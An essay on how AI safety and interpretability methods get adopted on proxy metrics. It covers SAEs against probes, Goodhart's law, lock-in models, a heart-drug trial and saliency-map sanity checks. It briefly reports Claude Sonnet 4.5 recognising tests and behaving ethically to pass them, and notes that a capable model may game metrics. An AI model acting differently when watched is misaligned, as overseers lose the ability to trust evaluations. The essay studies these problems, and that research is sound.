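# Adopting alignment methods before measuring what they are for: cases, results and decision procedures

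## What it means to adopt a method before measuring what it is for

AI safety researchers build methods for looking inside neural networks, removing dangerous knowledge from them and predicting how they will behave. Whether such a method achieves its purpose is often hard to measure, so researchers judge it by something easier to measure. Several times since the 2010s, a large part of the field has committed to a method based on these easier measures before anyone directly tested whether it achieved its purpose.

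Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a recent case. An SAE is a separate neural network that expresses a language model's internal numbers as a mixture of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, according to the company's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported that SAEs did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler classifier, at detecting harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. They had chosen the task partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it.

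### Inside a language model

A language model is a stack of *layers*. Text enters as lists of numbers, each layer turns the lists it receives into new ones, and the last layer's output gives the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment. In notation simplified from *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a₀ = x and aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), where x is the input and fₖ is the computation in layer k. The numbers in aₖ are that layer's *activations*, which change with every input. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside fₖ, and they stay fixed while the model runs.

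Part of each layer's work passes through *neurons*, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define as the hidden units of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The obvious way to study a network is to look at its neurons one at a time, and the obvious trouble is that many of them seem to be *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous, as Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls, sat in an image model and responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction, meaning a pattern spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap. An activation vector is then a sum

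a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

in which m, the number of feature directions d, is much larger than the number of entries in a, and nearly all the coefficients c are zero for any one input. SAEs are an attempt to recover the d's. Most current interpretability tools work with learned features or with directions, and few with neurons, according to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

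To train a *linear probe*, a researcher collects activations a for labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·a + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. A *steering vector* v changes the model's behaviour by replacing a with a + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. Anthropic's researchers used one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 after its rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Google DeepMind reports that misaligned behaviour returned at roughly 8% when the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested. *Fine-tuning*, unlike steering, changes the model's weights, by training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data.

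It is easy to conclude too much from probes and steering vectors. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that the activations carry enough information to predict a concept, but the model may not use that information. Successful steering shows that the vector can be used to control the model's behavior, but the vector may mix several concepts.

How well a result generalizes also depends on the test data. An *in-distribution* test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, while an *out-of-distribution* test uses examples from a different source. For example, Smith and colleagues trained their detectors on requests wrapped in four jailbreaks (prompts designed to stop a model from refusing), then tested them on two other jailbreaks. Out-of-distribution results matter more for safety because the situations people worry about most have not happened yet.

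### Targets, proxies and baselines

A method's *target property* is whatever makes it worth having. Google DeepMind hoped SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, which would have made much other work easier. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an SAE's dictionary against, so researchers optimise a *proxy metric*, a quantity that is easier to measure and stands in for the target (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *SAEBench*). The usual proxy for SAEs is how accurately the dictionary rebuilds the activations with a given number of active entries.

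The gap between proxy and target can be wide. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could directly measure how many of those features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features are far more common than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. Real activations may have a different structure, so those percentages don't transfer to language models, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well while missing most of the features.

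Scores also need a baseline for comparison. The *simple baseline* is the existing method that could do the same job with the fewest resources, which in DeepMind's experiment was the linear probe. A *null baseline* is the method being tested, with the part that should matter replaced by something random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a similar test from 2009, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found significant brain activity because it failed to correct for the number of comparisons it made. Korznikov and colleagues ran the equivalent test for SAEs by forcing the dictionary directions, or the patterns of when latents fire, to stay at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs.

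Comparisons with a simple baseline and a null baseline reveal different faults. A method that loses to a simple baseline may work well and still not justify the resources it requires. If a method only ties with a null baseline, its score comes from something other than the part researchers were counting on.

*Lock-in* is continued investment in a method because of what people have already built around it, even when a fresh comparison would favour another. For example, a laboratory might have a library of trained SAEs, code for scoring them and staff who know both. If a new SAE project would take a week and a project on a rival method three months, the laboratory would keep choosing SAEs even where a newcomer would not. Economists have modelled this sort of process since the 1980s. Proxy metrics contribute to lock-in. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) describes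 how SAE designs advance through small comparisons on a standard set of metrics and later work builds on whichever variant won, so that if the metrics are unreliable, effort goes into changes that only look like improvements.

### Early bets, untestable bets and lock-in

Committing to a method early is sometimes a reasonable bet, even if a direct test later goes badly. For example, researchers often grade an SAE latent by its automated interpretability score, which rates how well a language model's description of the latent predicts when it is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that the latents often scored about as well as latents from properly trained models. This counts against the metric, but Bricken and colleagues had made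 much the same comparison in 2023 on one-layer models, and there the score did separate trained from random. Heap and colleagues saw the same pattern in small models, with the gap narrowing as models grew towards 6.9 billion parameters. Someone who backed SAEs in 2023 because of the one-layer result had seen the right null baseline, at a scale where the metric passed. If researchers omitted anything, it was repeating the comparison later on larger models.

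Other bets are made before anyone can measure the target property. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that can't be told apart by looking or weighing, only with a magnet. For several safety questions, the means of measurement became available only recently. To test a method for suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, researchers need a model with strong awareness of this kind, which is why Sonnet 4.5 was useful. To test a method for uncovering hidden goals, they need a model with a hidden goal that somebody knows about. Researchers now create such models, called *model organisms*, by training in a flaw that colleagues who don't know what it is then try to find. Where the best available test is very poor, Google DeepMind thinks it is usually right to wait for more capable models. A group that commits to a method anyway is gambling,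 which may be defensible if it says so and risks little.

The remaining case is *lock-in*, in which researchers could have measured the target property but didn't, or kept investing in the method after a bad result because so much was already built on it.

Telling these apart first requires evidence about timing. If the labelled data, the rival method and suitable models all existed when the field committed, the test could have been run, and its absence needs explaining. It also matters which baselines the adopters ran, and whether they wrote down beforehand what result would change their minds. Where the money and people go after a negative result, and why, is further evidence. Continued work doesn't prove lock-in, because a method can fail at one job and be good at another. Google DeepMind, for example, still considers SAEs useful for finding things inside a model that nobody was looking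 for. It is harder to judge whether a group starting today, with none of the existing tools, would choose this method for this job.

DeepMind's own case is mixed on these criteria. Linear probes existed well before 2024, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on them from 2018. The team has since written that it made significant tactical errors and would have moved faster had it measured progress on practical tasks. But the team itself ran the test that went against SAEs, published the result and cut back its SAE research in response, which a locked-in group would be unlikely to do. The whole shift from neurons to SAEs is a larger and more contentious candidate, and Cammarata thinks it rested on misread evidence.

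### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a pattern found in past data is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded this and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* split the law into four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple models of them. Below, G is the goal and M is the metric.

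In **regressional** Goodhart, the metric M equals the goal G plus noise, so choosing the option with the highest M selects for high noise as well as high G. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, an option that scores 2 on M has an expected G of only 1. Garrabrant gives the example of basketball, where height helps but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who may be 6′3″. Chanin found something similar in research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He trained four close variants of one SAE design three times each, from different random starting points, and on several standard metrics a different variant scored best in each of the three repeats.

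**Extremal** failures occur when hard optimisation leaves the ordinary range over which the relationship between M and G held. The tallest person on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Karvonen and colleagues describe an SAE equivalent in which a dictionary of infinite size with one active entry at a time could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly while offering no insight. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

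In the **causal** case, M and G move together because of some third factor, and a researcher raises M in a way that doesn't affect G, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, length predicts quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

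In the adversarial case, someone with a different goal learns what the metric is and games it, as when aspiring basketball players lie about their height. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't do this because it has no goals, but a capable language model may be able to. Sonnet 4.5's 0% result on its alignment tests is at least a closely related case.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category covers too much and that the regressional effect isn't what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because regressional error is present whenever a metric is imperfect and on its own gives no reason to abandon the metric. The highest-scoring option is still the best guess. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric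 is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between metric and goal. When very large discrepancies are common enough, options with such discrepancies dominate the top of the ranking, from which an optimiser selects.

Goodhart's law is the wrong diagnosis when the proxy never tracked the target, as sometimes happens. Chanin found that two metrics in the standard SAE suite, at their most inclusive setting, fell as training went on, so anyone who trusted them would have preferred an untrained SAE. Optimisation pressure had not spoiled those metrics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of fault separately, as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity the claim is about. It may be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability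 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, although they inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which authors may use loosely.

### Why the known cases give no failure rate

Cases of early adoption become well known because something went wrong. A method that a field adopts on proxy evidence and that later passes the direct test rarely gets a retrospective. Counting only the well-known cases therefore gives a failure rate near 100%, whatever the true rate is. Estimating the true rate would require a list of every method that researchers adopted on proxy evidence in some period, compiled regardless of how each turned out.

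The record also misses failures, since groups can drop a method without writing anything. DeepMind released its negative result on SAEs as informal notes that the team had not considered a good fit for a paper. Comparisons between fields are also unreliable. In his notes to a comic song called *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford says that interpretability researchers worry more about their methods than anyone else in AI, but that their field is not in worse shape than the others. If he is right, so many of the known cases come from interpretability partly because its researchers write about their mistakes.

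## Why fields settle early: models and a medical precedent, 1985–2017

A group can settle on the worse of two methods even when every member chooses sensibly. Economists showed this with simple models in the 1980s, and philosophers of science later built versions about researchers. The people in those models learn directly, if imperfectly, about the payoff they care about. In a well-documented medical case, doctors relied on an indirect measure instead. For years they prescribed heart drugs because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial found that patients taking some of these drugs were more likely to die than patients given a placebo.

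### Early adopters and increasing returns

Many technologies get better as more people use them, because users find faults and makers fix them. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled what happens when two such technologies compete, and he published the best-known version of the model in 1989. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce a table from the 1989 article. These are some of its columns, with the payoff to each adopter:

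| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter compares 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. That makes A slightly better for the next person, who still sees only 4 from B and also chooses A, as does everyone after them. After 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 20 to each of them. B would be worth 34 to each if all 100 had adopted it instead, but nobody ever starts using it.

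Chance plays no part in this table, because everyone has the same preferences. It enters when adopters differ. Suppose that half of all newcomers are of type R and like A, that the other half are of type S and like B, and that they arrive in random order. A newcomer's favourite is worth 10 and the other technology 5, plus 2 for each person already using it:

- type R gets 10 + 2a from A and 5 + 2b from B
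- type S gets 5 + 2a from A and 10 + 2b from B

where a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. If the first three arrivals happen to be R, they all choose A. The next S would get 5 + 6 = 11 from A and only 10 from B, so S chooses A too, and so does everyone afterwards. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets three ahead. Until then, A's lead goes up or down by one at random, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses.

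With these numbers, the contest takes nine adopters on average to settle. If the technologies start level, each wins half the time, but a head start of one adopter raises A's chance to two in three, and a head start of two to five in six. An observer who knew all the adopters' preferences but not the order in which they arrived couldn't predict the winner.

The outcome is also hard to reverse. Once A leads by ten, even an S adopter gets 15 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 14 for B would not get anyone to choose it, and the gap widens with every further adopter. Arthur contrasts this with technologies that get worse as they spread, such as hydroelectric power, where the good dam sites run out. In that case the competing technologies end up sharing the market, and the effects of early accidents disappear.

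Liebowitz and Margolis object that the table leaves out most of what people do to avoid such traps. A company that owned B could pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. Adopters who could see the whole table and expected a hundred others to follow would choose B from the start. The trap also requires the two payoff lines to cross, so B must begin worse and improve faster.

These objections are strong for video recorders but weaker for research methods. Few people own a research method and can profit from its spread, and nobody can look up how good an undeveloped method would be after a hundred groups had worked on it. Liebowitz and Margolis are also less confident that people escape such traps outside markets.

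They also separate cases by what people could have known. Sometimes an early choice persists and does no harm. Sometimes it turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time, and they don't count this as inefficient. They call it a market failure only when a better option was feasible and people could have recognised it. This is close to the distinction between lock-in and a bet that nobody could test.

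### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) introduced to economists. Around 1870 Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars, the metal arms carrying the letters, would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. Other companies soon built machines without typebars, some with the letters DHIATENSOR in the main row. Those ten letters can spell over 70% of English words. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, so the layout's lead was small.

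David puts the turning point in the late 1880s, when the inventors of touch typing designed it around Remington's keyboard. Employers now had more reason to buy a typewriter if many typists knew its layout, and typists had more reason to learn a layout that many offices used. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival designs began to offer QWERTY as an option, as the engineering reason for that layout was disappearing.

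This could only have done harm if a better keyboard existed. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented an alternative in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They report that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, supervised the Navy study, which they consider rigged, and that several other studies found little or no advantage for his layout. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) re-examined the keyboard's origins and evolution using probability theory and search experiments, and strongly sided with David.

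David's mechanism is convincing regardless of which keyboard is faster, because people who have trained on one keyboard and have equipment to match are reluctant to switch. But QWERTY is weak evidence that lock-in causes large losses. The case is also a reason to be careful with direct tests, because the most quoted measurement of typing speed came from a study run by the inventor of one of the keyboards.

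### Dividing a field between two methods

One protection against a bad early choice is to keep some people working on the option that looks worse. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked when a field does best by dividing its effort this way, even if everyone agrees about which option is more promising. In his main example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use either X-ray crystallography or guesswork and model-building, and all agree that crystallography is the better bet. If each chemist picks the better bet, they all use crystallography, and if it fails on this molecule, they never find the structure.

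Kitcher writes the chance that method i succeeds with n people working on it as

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k sets how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With N people in total, the field's overall chance is then highest when the number working on method 1 is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

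With 20 chemists, k = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, method 1 is twice as promising, and the formula gives 11.7, or about 12 people on method 1 and 8 on method 2. The field then has a 78.5% chance of success, compared with 58.9% if all 20 use method 1. Splitting the field does better because the twentieth person on method 1 would add about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on method 2 adds about 5.4.

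But a chemist who cares only about using the best method has no reason to be one of the eight. Kitcher suggests that ambition may provide one. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist using a crowded method can then improve their own odds of winning by switching to a less crowded one. In the example, chemists stop switching when 15 use method 1 and 5 use method 2. This gives the field a 76.0% chance of finding the structure, nearly as good as the best possible division.

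This doesn't always work. Some methods produce nothing until enough people work on them, so a researcher who switches alone gains nothing, and everyone may stay with the existing method. Kitcher suggests that the power of laboratory heads can help, because a director who switches methods brings a whole group along.

He also assumes that the chemists know roughly how promising each method is, and that anyone can recognise a correct answer. The second assumption matters a great deal, because competition spreads people across methods in his model by rewarding whoever solves the problem. If the prize went to the best score on a proxy metric, ambitious chemists could just as easily all choose the method that raises the score fastest.

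### Losing the better method to bad luck

Researchers usually have to use a method to find out how good it is. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how this can go wrong, starting with an example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. They initially put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the two more optimistic researchers try it.

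The new treatment is better, but each experiment has a 40% chance of giving a misleading result, so both do with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When this happens, the four researchers share the two bad results and update by Bayes' rule. Their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Because all are below one half, nobody tries the new treatment again, and further work with the old one provides no evidence about it. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own bad result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

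Zollman turned this into a computer simulation using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the version that Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, describe, the old treatment succeeds with probability 0.5. The new one succeeds with probability 0.501, but as far as the researchers know it could equally be 0.499. Each round goes as follows:

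1. Every researcher uses whichever treatment she currently thinks better, 1,000 times.
2. She counts the successes, and sees the counts of the colleagues she has links to.
3. She updates her belief about the new treatment on all of these results.

The simulation ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher sees only two neighbours, with a network in which everybody sees everything. Researchers in the ring took longer but found the truth more often. He then simulated every possible network of up to six people, 10,000 times each. Six-person groups found the truth roughly 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the network, and the best predictor of success among the standard network measures was low density, meaning that few of the possible links existed. In four of the five most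 reliable networks, removing any single link would have split the network in two. In a dense network, a run of bad results reaches everyone. When only one person was still using the new treatment, a dense network was almost three times as likely as a sparse one to have nobody using it in the next round.

In 2010 Zollman published a version in which researchers could hold a wider range of beliefs about the success rate, more or less firmly. Stubborn starting beliefs protected the better method, as sparse links did, because some people kept using it through the bad luck. But when he combined the two, disagreement could last indefinitely and the group failed to settle on the truth. Disagreement helps when it lasts long enough for the evidence to come in and then ends.

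The history of stomach ulcer research looks a lot like the early settling in these models. Researchers had suspected since 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded most of the field to give up the idea. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause most ulcers.

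Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks usually vanished. Zollman had thought it held whatever the difference between the two treatments. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51 instead of 0.501, and zero at 0.525 and above. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With 100 researchers and the original rate of 0.501, those in a ring found the truth every time and those in a fully connected network found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the full network took 20.

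The advantage of sparse networks is therefore limited to small groups with little data and two options that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in these simulations, and they mention two experiments on people that found some evidence of a similar effect, but they say that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model. They also point out that withholding data is an odd way to address a shortage of it. It would be better to have some researchers keep exploring the less popular option, or to agree on how much evidence the group needs before dropping one. This seems right, and it preserves the strongest part of Zollman's argument, that a field should not abandon an option too soon.

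Zollman's model explains how a group can abandon a good new method, but not how it can keep using a bad one. If the new method is worse, the people using it keep getting poor results and eventually give it up. They can find this out because every experiment in the model measures the thing that matters, with some noise, and enough experiments average out the noise. If everyone measures the wrong quantity, more experiments make them more confident without correcting the mistake.

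### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra, badly timed heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s drugs could suppress these beats very effectively, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two of them, flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986. Many doctors reasoned that because the extra beats were associated with sudden death, suppressing them should prevent some of the deaths. A doctor could check within days, with a portable heart monitor, that a drug was suppressing the beats, but finding out whether it saved lives required a large trial.

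The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987. Its design favored the drugs. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only patients whose irregular beats, the proxy metric, fell by at least 80% could enter the main comparison. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had suppressed their irregular beats or to a placebo.

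The trial's monitoring board stopped the use of encainide and flecainide in April 1989, because patients taking them were dying faster. Echt and colleagues gave the full results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, after an average of ten months of follow-up:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
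| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped to prevent. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, but that was stopped too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

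The trial could have been run earlier. The drugs, the patients and the idea of a placebo all existed before doctors began prescribing on a large scale, and once started, the trial produced an answer in less than two years. The obstacle was doctors' confidence in the drugs. Some thought it unethical to give a placebo to patients whose irregular beats a drug could suppress. After the trial, prescriptions fell sharply, and encainide's manufacturer took it off the US market in 1991.

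### Prentice's criteria

Medical researchers call a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989, the year the trial stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate has to do, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. His definition is that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Statisticians usually state his criteria as four conditions:

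- the treatment affects the surrogate
- the treatment affects the true outcome
- the surrogate predicts the true outcome
- once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome, or P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome satisfies only the condition about prediction. The condition about further information is much more demanding, because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

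In a hypothetical example, 6% of untreated patients with many irregular beats die within a year, compared with 3% of those with few. A drug reduces every patient's irregular beats from many to few. If the drug affects deaths only through the beats, deaths fall from 6% to 3%. But if it also kills 5% of patients in some other way, deaths rise to about 8%. The correlation among untreated patients is equally strong in both cases, and the drug suppresses the beats equally well, so researchers could not detect the harm from either fact.

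The irregular beats may also be only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described several such failures in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (1996). The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome, it may be on only one of several paths while the treatment acts through the others, or the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. A surrogate can therefore make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Beta blockers suppress irregular beats only modestly, but in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (1982) 7.2% of patients taking the beta blocker propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. A doctor who ranked heart drugs by how well they suppressed irregular beats would have ranked flecainide above propranolol.

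Prentice's criteria are hard to apply because checking them requires trials that measure both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate was supposed to make those expensive trials unnecessary. Such trials can show that a surrogate fails, but they can't quite prove that it holds, because a study that finds no remaining treatment effect after accounting for the surrogate may just have been too small to detect one. A surrogate that works for one kind of drug may also fail for another that acts differently. The criteria are more useful as a statement of the assumptions behind using a proxy than as a test, because few proxies are likely to pass.

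### Accelerated approval

If the treatment works, waiting for the true outcome also leads to deaths it could have prevented. AIDS patients and activists made this argument forcefully in the late 1980s, and in 1992 the FDA created *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out.

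In 2008, the FDA granted accelerated approval to the drug bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer, after a trial in which it roughly doubled the time before the cancer grew, from about 6 months to about 12. Later trials didn't confirm that benefit. They found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the FDA revoked the approval for breast cancer in 2011. The drug has serious side effects, and patients had taken it under this approval for more than three years.

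The FDA records every drug it approves in this way, so researchers can work out how often later trials confirm that the drugs help patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff did this for cancer drugs in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). Counting each use of a drug separately, they found 46 approved between 2013 and 2017, which left more than five years for follow-up trials. For 20 of the 46 (43%), a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

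The other 57% of the drugs may still have helped patients, since some of the trials were unfinished and others measured only a surrogate. But the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 approvals (63%) to regular ones, more than the number with a demonstrated benefit, which shows how a promise to test later can weaken. Liu and colleagues examined all 48 conversions among cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. They found that 19 were based on longer survival and 21 on a delay before the cancer grew, which is usually a surrogate. One was converted despite a negative confirmatory trial.

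A company whose drug is already on sale also has little reason to hurry a trial that might remove it from the market. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before granting approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail.

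## Heat-map explanations of image classifiers, 2013–2020

A *saliency map* is a heat map meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a classifier's decision. In the 2010s researchers invented many ways to make these maps and often judged them by eye. In 2018 a team mostly from Google Brain replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that some of the most attractive maps hardly changed, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the networks had learned.

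### How to make a saliency map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, x, and computes a score S for each class it knows, such as "wolf". The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one class's score, which gives each pixel i the value

∂S/∂xᵢ

One kind of heat map shows, for each pixel, how quickly the classifier's score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If the whole model were S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, where S is the score and x₁ and x₂ are pixel values, the map would be (3, −2) for every image. In a deep network the map varies from image to image, and *backpropagation* computes it by working backwards from the score through each layer to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published maps of this kind for deep image classifiers in 2013.

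Gradient maps tend to look noisy. Guided backpropagation (2014) cleans them up by changing the backward pass. Most networks contain *ReLU* units, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. At each of these units, guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients, which makes the maps look much more convincing.

Grad-CAM (2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. This layer produces a set of coarse grids A¹, A², …, each recording where in the image the network found a particular pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

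map = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

This highlights whole regions. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the result by the guided backpropagation map.

Integrated gradients (2017) addresses a different problem. Suppose that a score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the pixel's value is 2, the gradient is zero, although the pixel is responsible for the whole score. Integrated gradients starts from a reference image r, usually all black, and averages the gradient along the straight path from there to the real image:

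IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the average gradient is 0.5, so the pixel gets a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The values of all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the reference image's score.

### What users wanted and what persuaded them

Users wanted to see what evidence a model relied on, because image classifiers often learn shortcuts. One network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays relied on the type of scanner. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used an explanation method called LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. If heat maps could reliably reveal shortcuts, a hospital could find them before using a model on patients.

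Researchers had no independent record of the evidence a network used, so they could not check the maps against it. A map that outlined the wolf in a photo looked right, but it would have looked just as right if the network had used the snow. Some researchers tested more than appearance, for example by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the network's score fell. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did better than other methods on several such measures.

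### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks that had learned nothing useful. In the weight-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the layers nearest the score down to those nearest the pixels, and made a new map at each stage. They used 17 stages for Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

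In the label-randomisation test, the training labels were shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and a new network was trained on them until it got more than 95% of its training images right. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as evidence. In integrated gradients maps, the signs of the pixels, which show whether each counted for or against the class, became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several more stages of randomization.

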